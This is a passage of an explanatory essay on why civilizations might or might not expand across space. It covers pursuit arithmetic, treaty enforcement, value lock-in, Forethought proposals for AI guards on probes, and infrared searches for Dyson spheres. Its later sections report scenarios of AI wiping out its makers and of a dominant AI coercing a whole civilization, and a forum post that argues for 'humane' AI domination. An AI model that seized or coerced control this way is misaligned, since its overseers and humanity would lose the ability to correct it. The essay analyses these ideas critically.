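| Escapee's speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start | Length of the chase | Distance from home |
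|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.9c | 100 years | 125 years | 112 light-years |
| 0.5c | 0.6c | 10 years | 50 years | 30 light-years |
| 0.5c | 0.6c | 100 years | 500 years | 300 light-years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 100 years | 11,000 years | 11,000 light-years |
| 0.5c | 0.5c | Any | Never catches up | None |

A government with much better engines than its rebels can notice them late and still stop them, but once everyone has the same technology, it has to notice them immediately.

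These figures also assume that the escapee flies on without stopping. In the worked example of Hanson's frontier, colonists cross 30 light-years in 60 years and launch about 20 seeds some 27 years later, in year 87. A pursuer that sets out in year 100 is therefore already chasing more than one ship. It would also struggle to capture or destroy the colony, which on Hanson's assumptions would take few resources to defend.

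Enforcement may therefore require the expansion it is supposed to prevent. If a pursuer can't catch an escapee travelling at the same speed, a government that wants to keep a star empty needs something there before the escapee arrives. By Ivliev's figures, about 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light-years, so guarding them all would take at least that many probes. Even if the probes were small and quiet, the civilization would have expanded to every system it guarded.

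The guards could also become colonizers themselves. If each of 10,000 outposts had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, it would happen once a century on average. Identical guards would be more likely to fail together or not at all. That could make failures far rarer, but a single flaw might then turn every guard into a colonizer at once.

If nobody had left Earth yet, guarding the launch sites would be enough to prevent expansion into space. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are fairly optimistic that this could work in *AGI and Lock-in*, written in 2022 and published by Forethought in 2023. They consider an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance in a world with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such an institution could build loyal AI systems that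 far outnumber everyone else, and watch the rest of the population closely enough to stop anyone from settling empty parts of space. The institution would still have to leave Earth within a few billion years, before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and would then need to keep control of a moving population.

### Agreements and defence

Assadi's example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which was easy because anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot.

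Civilizations around different stars would notice cheating much later. Suppose two of them have promised not to expand, and each plans to launch its own probes as soon as it sees the other break the promise. If they are s light-years apart, the news takes s years to arrive. By then, probes travelling at a fraction v of light speed have covered vs light-years. The side that kept its promise gets only the stars that are nearer to it by more than this head start, which gives it the following share of the distant territory:

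share = (1 − v)/2

The split doesn't depend on the distance between the two homes. With probes at a tenth of light speed, the honest side still gets 45%, so cheating gains very little. At half the speed of light, it gets 25%, and at 0.99c only 0.5%. A threat to join the race therefore deters cheating between civilizations with slow ships but is almost useless against those with fast ones.

To do better, each side would need something at the other's launch site that could act immediately. Assadi mentions a proposal for "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement automatically. But rivals may find it hard to trust such a machine. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write code for checking whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The code had to look correct to expert readers but secretly give false results. The winning program altered how many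 bytes it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A probe would be far more complicated to inspect than that program.

Assadi is not convinced that AGIs could solve the problem, as some people expect, by showing each other their code or by rewriting themselves so that they cannot break a promise. If advanced AI resembles today's machine learning systems on a much larger scale, its code may be about as opaque to it as our brains are to us.

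A strong defensive advantage is more plausible in space than on Earth. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Interstellar distances might protect a civilization in the same way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other completely. Torres is more pessimistic because defensive technology has often lagged behind offensive technology, and even a short period of weakness could be fatal against a sufficiently destructive weapon.

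If defence has the advantage, a civilization can stay in its home system without being conquered. But defence protects only what it already holds, so expansion is fully optional only if the civilization is also content with one system permanently. A group that wanted more would still have to race others for unclaimed systems, though it could put off using their resources.

A defensive advantage that keeps isolated communities safe also helps rebels. If a small colony can hold its star against a large invading force, it can also hold it against its own government, which then can't easily punish anyone who has already landed.

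### Copying values without error

Fixed values would make much of this policing unnecessary, because no colony would want to break away. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

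Suppose a description of a civilization's goals is a billion bits long, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy picks up about 1,000 errors a year. If the civilization keeps several copies, compares them every year and resets each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if most copies of the same bit flip in the same year.

| Number of copies | Chance that any error survives in a given year |
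|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | 1 in 29 trillion |
| 9 | 1 in 8 quintillion |

With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is about one in eight billion. With any fixed number of copies, an uncorrected error will eventually occur, but each extra pair of copies multiplies the time this takes by almost 300,000. The calculation assumes that bits flip independently and that the comparison itself works, so it doesn't cover sabotage. Storing copies in many places helps protect against sabotage, since destroying them all would then take a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign.

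If colonies did copy their values this well, one might still grow faster than another because it landed near a better star, but its success would not favour any particular values.

### Learning, reinterpretation and bad starting points

Even if an AI's goals are copied perfectly, it may not keep acting on them. It has to learn facts and develop rules of thumb to deal with new situations, and this learning could gradually change its goals if they are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI's values may be too.

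They suggest several remedies for drift. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer. It could regularly reset machines that do routine work to a tested state, and have other machines supervise those that need long experience.

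This would work fairly well in space, because every colony could carry its own copy of the original and would not need to consult home. It is harder to settle what the copy should conclude. One goal Finnveden and colleagues consider is always to do what some particular group of humans would have wanted. Two colonies could store that instruction perfectly and still disagree about what those humans would have wanted done with something nobody had imagined when writing it, such as a planet of intelligent software.

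Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect such disagreements to grow. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people who value happiness and people who value the satisfaction of preferences agree today that good health is worth having. With far more power to shape lives, the first group might move towards undifferentiated bliss while the second fills the world with elaborate projects.

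An institution could avoid this by forbidding the kinds of thought that lead to it. Finnveden and colleagues describe a very conservative version that halts progress in philosophy, and a more extreme one that also halts technological and social progress. Stopping technology too early might prevent the institution from leaving Earth in time. Over longer distances, it would also let anyone who had kept improving their ships settle new territory first.

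Competition may create some of the pressure against stable values. A colony that insists on exact successors has to check each new design, while one that accepts roughly similar descendants can experiment and spread more freely. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, yet some of those colonies became extremely influential. On this argument, competition favours enough fidelity for descendants to share something with their founders, but less than the maximum. The argument applies only where competition continues, so a singleton could ignore it within its own territory, although it might stagnate if it suppressed all rivalry among its parts.

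The last objection is that the original goals may be wrong, in which case error correction would preserve the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, and that continuing to build more capable systems anyway could lead to permanent rule by misaligned AI. Even if AI is aligned, its makers may have bad values. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that almost every past society has made serious moral errors, such as slavery, and that settling space could spread our own errors irreversibly throughout the universe.

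These objections make identical copies of a single goal less attractive, but they do not rule out lasting values. A civilization that accepts some stagnation could probably keep its colonies' values much more similar than any human empire has.

### Stability leaves the filter in place

Even if every civilization locked in its values perfectly, selection between civilizations would be unaffected. Suppose 100 civilizations each fix their values permanently. Ninety stay home, nine expand at half the speed of light, and one expands at 90% of the speed of light. If the ten that expand start together and have plenty of room, the fastest settles about 39% of the total settled volume, because volume grows with the cube of speed. The ninety that stay home hold almost none of it.

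Lock-in could even strengthen the case that expansionist values will dominate. Expanders with fixed values won't lose interest in expansion after settling a region, so the region stays under the values that led them to take it. Those values might, however, include a plan to eventually stop expanding and do something else.

If a galaxy has 1,000 civilizations and each decides independently, each must be about 99.93% likely to stay home forever for there to be an even chance that they all do. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition recurs whenever civilizations from two planets meet, but sets it aside to keep the paper manageable. Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the main exception to their claim that a dominant institution could protect itself, because an alien civilization might already be more powerful than the institution at first contact.

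Hanson grants that banning expansion would put a civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one. He doubts this would change many minds, since the meeting might be a billion years away and the reasons for the ban would be immediate.

### Proposals to delay or regulate settlement

Torres concluded in a journal article, quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), that colonization should come as late as possible: "the longer the delay, the better". Besides making the argument about distance, Torres expects people on different worlds to develop into different species with their own languages, religions and ways of thinking. These species would struggle to trust each other, and each would see its neighbours' defences as preparations for an attack. Deterrence would also be unreliable because, with billions of possible attackers, a victim might not know whom to punish.

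Ćirković rejects most of this. Like Rees and Livio, he expects postbiological civilizations to leave behind natural selection and the aggression it produces, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to fight anyway. He also calls the more extreme weapons unrealistic. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart, for example, would take more energy than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if all their mass were converted to energy. Finally, he argues that the same reasoning would justify rigid and repressive control of people on Earth, since they too can diverge and fight.

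His point about repression is the strongest of these, because a ban that tolerates only one escape in a million years would need very thorough surveillance. His argument about aggression sits awkwardly with another in the same paper. He says that an AI bent on making spaceships would easily beat one bent on making paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values, while paperclip-making dwindled to nothing. That is natural selection among machines, so machines have not left it behind after all. (A paperclip-maker could also build spaceships first and paperclips later.)

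Forethought, a research organization that studies how to handle rapid AI progress, has examined options between banning space expansion and leaving it unrestricted. William MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, lists widespread space settlement and AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that could shape the future for an extremely long time. MacAskill thinks such developments are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but he is not very confident that they will occur.

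The most detailed proposal of this kind is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor. They oppose "galactic anarchy", in which each probe may found any kind of society. They want every probe leaving the Solar System to carry a superintelligent AI that is stronger than anyone else in the colony and copies itself into every probe the colony sends onward. The AI is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attackers, and it would do a similar job.

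*A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that the guard has to travel with the colonists because nobody could punish a violation afterwards across such distances. The guard would enforce only a narrow code, under which colonies must respect property rights and must not destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. They could otherwise live as they pleased.

Delaney and Taylor consider disasters as well as races. One possibility is *vacuum decay*, in which an experiment tips empty space into a more stable state and starts a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. Ćirković considers this pure speculation. But if such a disaster is possible, expansion multiplies the danger. If each of 100 billion settled systems had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing one each century, there would be about 100 of these disasters every century.

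The property rule could greatly slow a race, because guards on every ship could enforce claims to stars that nobody had reached yet. In Hanson's model, such claims cannot be enforced. The guards would add very little weight to a probe, so a civilization that used them would hardly fall behind its neighbours. In this respect, agreed limits are much easier to sustain than staying home.

However, *A nightwatchman on every probe* requires the machines to be perfectly reliable. That is not achievable today, but the paper suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software may eventually make it possible. The abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page lists the main drawbacks as lock-in, pervasive surveillance and the risk that identical guards would all fail in the same way. A badly written code would be very hard to change once the guards were spread over millions of light-years,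 and a single unguarded probe launched before the rule took effect could escape it.

Other proposals have different tradeoffs. A civilization could limit the resources each colony owns, so that none could cause a disaster that requires the energy of many stars. But colonies might secretly pool their resources, and an enforcer strong enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. Alternatively, the civilization could send out machines that only gather energy, and allow no independent minds beyond the home system. Or it could put the same AI in charge everywhere, which would avoid conflict between colonies but leave them all vulnerable to the same mistake.

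Any of these rules would need someone able to impose it before the first interstellar launch. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse ask whether the first country or company to grow rapidly in space could lock everyone else out, either by taking scarce orbits and lunar sites or by shooting down rockets. In their abstract, published by Forethought, they estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it gives decisive power. If they are roughly right, a single actor probably could not impose the rules just by getting into space first. The rules would have to come from an agreement, and critics of work on space governance point out that such treaties have been hard to get and that a sufficiently dominant power could ignore them.

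### Norms between civilizations

Rules made on Earth would bind only people and machines from Earth. Bostrom has suggested that civilizations may share norms, which could in principle restrain all of them without a common government.

Advanced civilizations might all hold back because they reason their way to the same moral views. This could happen if there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover, and those facts forbid grabbing galaxies. Assadi considers moral convergence possible even without such facts, provided that different people's values lead to the same conclusions after careful reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* casts doubt on convergence, mainly by arguing that people with different starting values and ways of reflecting could reach very different conclusions without making any mistakes. This should apply even more strongly to species that evolved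 separately. A civilization might also discover the right norm and not care about it.

Norms could instead rest on a shared interest in not wasting resources, but Locusts would have no more reason to follow them than to join an agreement to slow down. Unless Locusts destroy themselves first, even a few that ignore the norms would leave a galaxy as unprotected as a few escapes from a ban would.

Norms that not everyone accepts need enforcement. Hanson suggests that if some UFOs were alien craft (which he thinks is plausible but much less certain than the existence of grabby aliens), their owners would probably have kept their own people from expanding for many millions of years, and would be here to make us follow the same rule. To enforce that rule everywhere, a civilization would need a presence near every planet where a new species might learn to build starships, so it would already have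 sent its machines across the Galaxy.

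## What searches of the sky can and cannot show

A civilization that uses a lot of energy has to give off a lot of heat, whatever it uses the energy for. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for this heat, which they could detect even if the civilization wasn't trying to contact anyone. He imagined a civilization surrounding its star with structures that absorb the starlight (a *Dyson sphere*). The structures would dim the star and glow in the infrared. At 300 K, about room temperature, the glow would peak at a wavelength of roughly 10 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint.

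On the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, a Type II civilization uses the power of a whole star, and a Type III civilization uses the power of a whole galaxy. If the fastest expanders fill their galaxies and use most of the starlight, some galaxies should contain Type III civilizations. By Hart's reasoning, few galaxies should be partly settled, because filling a galaxy takes little time compared with its age.

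### Waste heat and radio signals from galaxies

In 2015, Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues searched for Type III galaxies using data from the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a space telescope that mapped the whole sky. They surveyed about 100,000 galaxies, while the only earlier published search of this kind covered 163.

The team assumed that each galaxy contained only old stars and alien machinery, so all the extra infrared light counted as waste heat. Real galaxies also contain warm dust, so this assumption overstates how much energy aliens could be using. Even so, no galaxy seemed to turn more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty seemed to turn more than 50% into waste heat. These are presumably dusty galaxies forming many stars, although the team had not rigorously checked this.

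The thresholds are high because ordinary dust looks much like waste heat. A civilization that had settled half its galaxy and captured 80% of the starlight there would reprocess 40% of the galaxy's starlight, which is below even the lower threshold. If a civilization generated its own power without blocking starlight, the survey would rule out only a power supply more than 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

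A 2026 paper in the series by Wright and colleagues describes a larger search by Lacki, which covered about three million galaxies and could have detected Type III versions of the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years. Lacki found none and concluded that Type III societies effectively do not exist in the observable universe. But his limits apply only to galaxies where very cold structures block all the starlight.

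The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) interprets the failure to find dimmed galaxies as a sign that Type III civilizations usually concentrate in one place instead of spreading out. This assumes that such civilizations exist, but the results fit equally well with there being none.

Radio searches have found nothing either. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies, with limits on transmitter power of around 10^22 watts, or about 1/40,000 of the Sun's output. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in 2,000 galaxies with 100 billion stars has a beacon of Type III power at 250 GHz. These results are weaker evidence about expansion than the infrared ones, since a civilization could fill a galaxy without broadcasting.

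### Seven stars with too much infrared light

Astronomers can detect much smaller projects around nearby stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and looked for structures that block at least a tenth of a star's light. WISE had detected about 320,000 of these stars at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared each one with 220,745 simulated combinations of star and Dyson sphere, then removed poor matches, young stars in dusty clouds and unreliable detections.

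This left 368 stars. The team inspected the images and rejected 361, mostly because another source overlapped the star. The remaining seven were all M dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than the Sun. An earlier paper from the project had used more than 100 million stars to show that at most about 1 in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere of the kind easiest to detect.

Follow-up studies soon cast doubt on the seven candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources within about five arcseconds of three of them (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). M dwarfs rarely emit detectable steady radio waves, so the sources were more likely distant galaxies. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) used sharper images to identify the source near candidate G as a galaxy with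 an active black hole.

In another paper from the project, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven stars and three similar ones. Apart from the infrared light, all ten looked like ordinary M dwarfs, and the data did not clearly explain the excess. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. In each case, the extra light came from a galaxy billions of light-years away that appeared about one arcsecond from the star. WISE had blended the two. A Dyson sphere would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the Webb telescope to separate from its star.

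*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked older images of the nine candidates other than G. The table combines these findings with the radio and Webb results.

| Candidates | Evidence that the infrared light comes from something else |
|---|---|
| D, E and G | Direct images of a background galaxy |
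| B and C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive |
| F, H and J | Marginal |
| I | None obvious |

Candidate I is not as promising as it looks here, because the older images of D had shown no obvious problem either.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few of their candidates. They estimated that a star has about a 12-in-a-million chance of appearing close enough to a suitable galaxy in the sky, and applied this only to stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three accidental matches. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 matches. Zackrisson and colleagues caution that 60 is too high, because other steps would have removed many of these matches, but they think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

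### How many civilizations could we have seen?

These searches count stars and galaxies, but the selection argument is about civilizations. A galaxy without detectable waste heat may contain a thousand civilizations that did not expand, or none.

Suppose 1,000 civilizations had arisen near enough and early enough for us to see any expansion, and we saw none. If each has an independent chance p of expanding visibly, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we could say with 95% confidence that the share that expands visibly is below 0.3%. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies the same rule to galaxies, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/N when there are no cases among N galaxies.

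Nobody knows whether the right number of civilizations is 1,000, and the limit depends entirely on it:

| Civilizations we could have seen | 95% limit on the share that expands visibly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

The searches put an upper limit only on the number of civilizations multiplied by the share that expands. If they could detect every visible expansion, they would show that this product is probably below about three. The sky would look the same with a million civilizations that almost never expand as with no civilizations at all.

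The selection argument is about which civilizations would hold the territory if some did expand. An empty sky does not refute it, because there may have been no expanding civilizations in view for selection to favour.

### Fast fronts give little warning

We may not see even a very loud civilization, because its light may not have reached us yet. Suppose one starts expanding at 0.9c from a home 100 million light-years away. The first light from the expansion reaches us after 100 million years and the front after about 111 million, so we can see the civilization coming for only about 11 million years.

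For a distance of d light-years and a front moving at a fraction v of light speed, the warning time in years is:

warning time = d(1/v − 1)

A civilization expanding toward us from 100 million light-years away would be visible for 100 million years before it arrived if it travelled at 0.5c, but for only about one million years at 0.99c.

These times also give the chance of seeing such a civilization, assuming it was equally likely to start expanding at any time in the past and has not reached us. At 0.9c, it must have started within the last 111 million years, and we can see it only if it started in the first 11 million years of that period, so the chance is about 10%. At any distance, the chance is 1 − v, where v is the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. It is 50% for a front at 0.5c and 1% for a front at 0.99c.

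If selection favours fast expansion, the civilizations that end up with the most space are the hardest to see before they arrive, and searches are much better at finding slower ones.

A delay between arriving and building, as in Olson's examples, makes the problem worse. If the civilization 100 million light-years away took 10 million years to visibly change its own surroundings, the warning time at 0.9c would shrink from 11 million years to one million. With a delay of 100 million years, its probes would get here before we could see the changes.

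This problem does not apply to grabby civilizations that started earlier. One that set out at 0.9c from 100 million light-years away more than 111 million years ago should already be here. The Solar System looks untouched, which is better evidence against old, fast, loud civilizations nearby than any telescope survey, but it does not rule out quiet or recent ones.

### Expansionists might destroy or exhaust themselves

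Some civilizations may try to expand but not last. Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that societies devoted to territory and violence do not long survive the invention of apocalyptic weapons, so they expected only peaceful ones to last. This is also a selection argument, but here selection favours the societies that survive rather than those that expand fastest.

It counts against conquest more than against expansion, though, because a peaceful society could still send probes to lifeless star systems.

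Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in 2009 that civilizations that grow too quickly exhaust the resources they depend on and collapse, leaving those that expand slowly or not at all. Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested in 2022 that every civilization eventually either collapses or deliberately settles into a steady state that rules out expansion across space.

Steady growth in energy use quickly runs into limits. At 1% growth a year, energy use increases about 20,000-fold in 1,000 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts the limit for a single planet at around Type I, meaning energy use equal to all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Moving industry into space partly avoids this limit, because the heat can escape from a larger area. A civilization that cares about sustainability might therefore have a reason to leave its planet.

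Expansion into space cannot keep up with exponential growth for long. If the edge of a settled region moves outward at a constant speed, the region's volume after t years grows by a fraction 3/t per year. After 300 years, this is down to 1% a year, even if the edge moves at the speed of light. A civilization that needs faster growth cannot get it from expansion alone, but it can accept slower growth and keep spreading.

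The usual reply to all these proposals is that a few survivors would be enough. If 10,000 civilizations start to expand and 99.9% of them destroy themselves, about ten remain, and these can take the territory the others would have taken. Collapse explains an empty sky only if it is almost certain or if few civilizations try to expand.

For collapse to end an expansion, colonies must also collapse faster than they can found new ones. Suppose 90% of colonies collapse before launching any probes, and each of the others founds 20 more. The average colony then has two successors, and the expansion continues. If 96% collapse, the average is 0.8, and the lineage eventually dies out.

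Expansion could also fail in some places but not others. Ivliev describes a model by Geoffrey Landis in which probes have a limited range and some colonies stop expanding, so large regions remain unsettled. The Sun might be in one of these gaps. If the gaps were large enough, the infrared surveys could miss the settled regions.

### Fast civilizations might choose to be quiet

A civilization could expand rapidly without building structures that we could see. Collectors around a star take time to build, and probes could instead get nuclear fuel from planets, their atmospheres or the stellar wind. A civilization might also expand out of curiosity or to detect threats early, and neither goal would require it to use up whole stars.

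Competition could even favour civilizations that expand without leaving much trace. When two expanding civilizations meet, both may be better off sharing territory than fighting over it. Large-scale construction makes sharing harder, because it leaves less for a partner to use and can look like an attempt to take everything. It also shows attackers where the resources are. The most widespread civilizations might therefore be those that planned from the start to leave little trace. They might not even prevent new civilizations from arising in their territory, so we could be living in space that one of them already occupies.

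Timing is a problem for this argument, because the pressure to be quiet comes mostly from other civilizations. Hanson and colleagues estimate that a grabby civilization would hold at least 100,000 galaxies before meeting its neighbours on all sides. Until it nears another civilization, being loud may do it no harm. To stay quiet, it would have to anticipate the meeting long before it happened and stop every faction from building around its stars. A civilization with enough foresight and control might do this, but it would be choosing to be quiet before selection could favour quietness.

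Deferred spending is a simpler but temporary reason for quiet. If a civilization waits to use its stars until the race for territory is over, they will shine normally in the meantime.

Ivliev expects AI to expand quietly, with each successful probe producing two or three more, and between a million and a billion sites after a few million years. Launching a billion probes, at his figure of 12.5 gigawatt-hours each, would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a tenth of a millisecond, which is too little for any infrared survey to detect.

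He nevertheless concludes from the absence of probes in the Solar System that probably no old civilization capable of autonomous space industry ever arose within reach of us. His own numbers make this inference weak. A billion sites would cover only 1% of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, so the Solar System could easily have been left out. A dormant 10 kg object on an asteroid would also be very hard to find. If such a civilization had a 1% chance of leaving a probe here, and we had a 10% chance of noticing it, there would be a 99.9% chance of our finding nothing.

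His conclusion would be more persuasive if every star system received many probes, but an expansion that thorough might no longer be so quiet.

### AI as a cause of extinction

Ivliev mentions Garrett's proposal that the rapid development of AI may be a *Great Filter*, an obstacle that very few civilizations get past. On this view, AI stops civilizations before they are securely established on more than one planet, while a single disaster could still kill everyone.

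This runs into Walton's problem of the missing machines. For us to see no machines, the AI must die as well, stay at home, or expand unnoticed. A commenter on the forum post *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* objected similarly that we see no traces of large AI-run civilizations either.

Suppose AI destroys all of 1,000 civilizations, and each AI then has a 1% chance of expanding visibly. We would expect ten visible expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.004%. The 0.3% limit on the share that expand visibly applies to the AIs as it would have applied to their makers, so the absence of visible expansions would be just as surprising if AIs had replaced their makers.

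Garrett's proposal best explains why we haven't detected other civilizations if the AI dies too. For example, the AI might be an automated weapons system that can start a war but cannot run a factory. Comments on the post suggest that a more capable AI could also destroy itself in conflicts with other AIs. But if even a few AIs can maintain themselves and want more resources, their creators' extinction could make a civilization easier to detect, because it removes the people who might have objected to expansion.

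### AI as an enforcer

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* proposes that AI usually keeps civilizations small without necessarily killing anyone. Its argument has four steps:

1. Large-scale space industry requires an enormous amount of computing.
2. Once that much computing exists, economic pressure produces AGI before the civilization becomes visible from far away.
3. Biological people would not restrain their own expansion for long.
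4. Something must therefore be stopping them, and the best candidate is an AI powerful enough to control a whole civilization.

The post considers three methods the AI could use to prevent expansion. The AI could persuade everyone not to expand, but this would have to work on everybody, permanently. It could exterminate its makers, but then it would also have to restrain itself. The post therefore considers the third method, coercion, the most likely. The post concludes that the empty sky is evidence against futures in which AI leaves people free to expand, and that alignment researchers should perhaps aim for a more humane form of domination.

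A dominant AI would make restraint much easier to explain within one civilization. Suppose a civilization has 1,000 independent factions, each with a 0.1% chance of expanding. The chance that at least one expands is 63%. If a single AI decides for everyone, and is as unlikely to expand as each faction was, the chance falls to 0.1%.

But the argument does not show that the AI would choose to limit expansion. An AI that can prevent all expansion can also order it, and has a good reason to do so if its goal is open-ended. Domination can explain the silence only if almost every dominant AI wants a small territory. Hart raised the same difficulty for the idea that all aliens prefer to stay at home.

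The post also gives little weight to the possibility that humanity is the first civilization, and grants only a modest chance that we are early and that a weaker obstacle is enough to explain the silence. But the sky could be silent even if we are not the first. If only three civilizations have ever arisen where we could see them, it would not be very surprising if all three had stayed home without being forced to. The case for changing the aims of alignment research therefore depends on how many civilizations have arisen, which nobody knows.

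### What would tell these explanations apart

The explanations predict different discoveries, although some of the predicted objects would be extremely hard to find:

| Explanation | What astronomers might find |
|---|---|
| Loud civilizations exist but are too distant or too recent | Eventually, a growing region of altered stars or galaxies |
| Expansionists collapse | Abandoned structures around many neighbouring stars |
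| Fast civilizations choose to be quiet | Small installations in many systems, with almost no waste heat |
| AI expands to preserve knowledge and life | Dormant probes, small-scale mining or groups of planets with unusual signs of life |
| AI destroys its makers and then dies | Home planets with traces of industry but nothing still working |
| AI destroys its makers and then stays home | Working machines in one system, with no living builders |
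| A dominant AI suppresses expansion | Heavy computing around one star, with untouched stars nearby |
| Civilizations are very rare | Nothing, however sensitive the search |

A confirmed Dyson sphere would be especially useful because astronomers could examine the neighbouring stars. If many of those also had Dyson spheres, that would mean the civilization had spread. If the neighbours looked untouched, and the structure was old enough for probes to have reached them, the civilization had probably stayed in its own system or expanded in ways that are very hard to detect.

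An isolated Dyson sphere would not show whether an AI had forbidden expansion or the inhabitants were content with one star. A small probe in the Solar System would be strong evidence of quiet expansion but might reveal little about its makers' motives. We would probably need to read the probe's instructions or receive a message to find out who made the decisions.

To test for selection among colonies, astronomers would need to observe a large settled region. They could compare the ages of settlements at different distances from the centre to work out how fast the front had moved at each stage. If the front had sped up, as it did when cane toads spread across Australia, that would be some evidence that faster colonies had come to dominate the front, though better engines could have the same effect.
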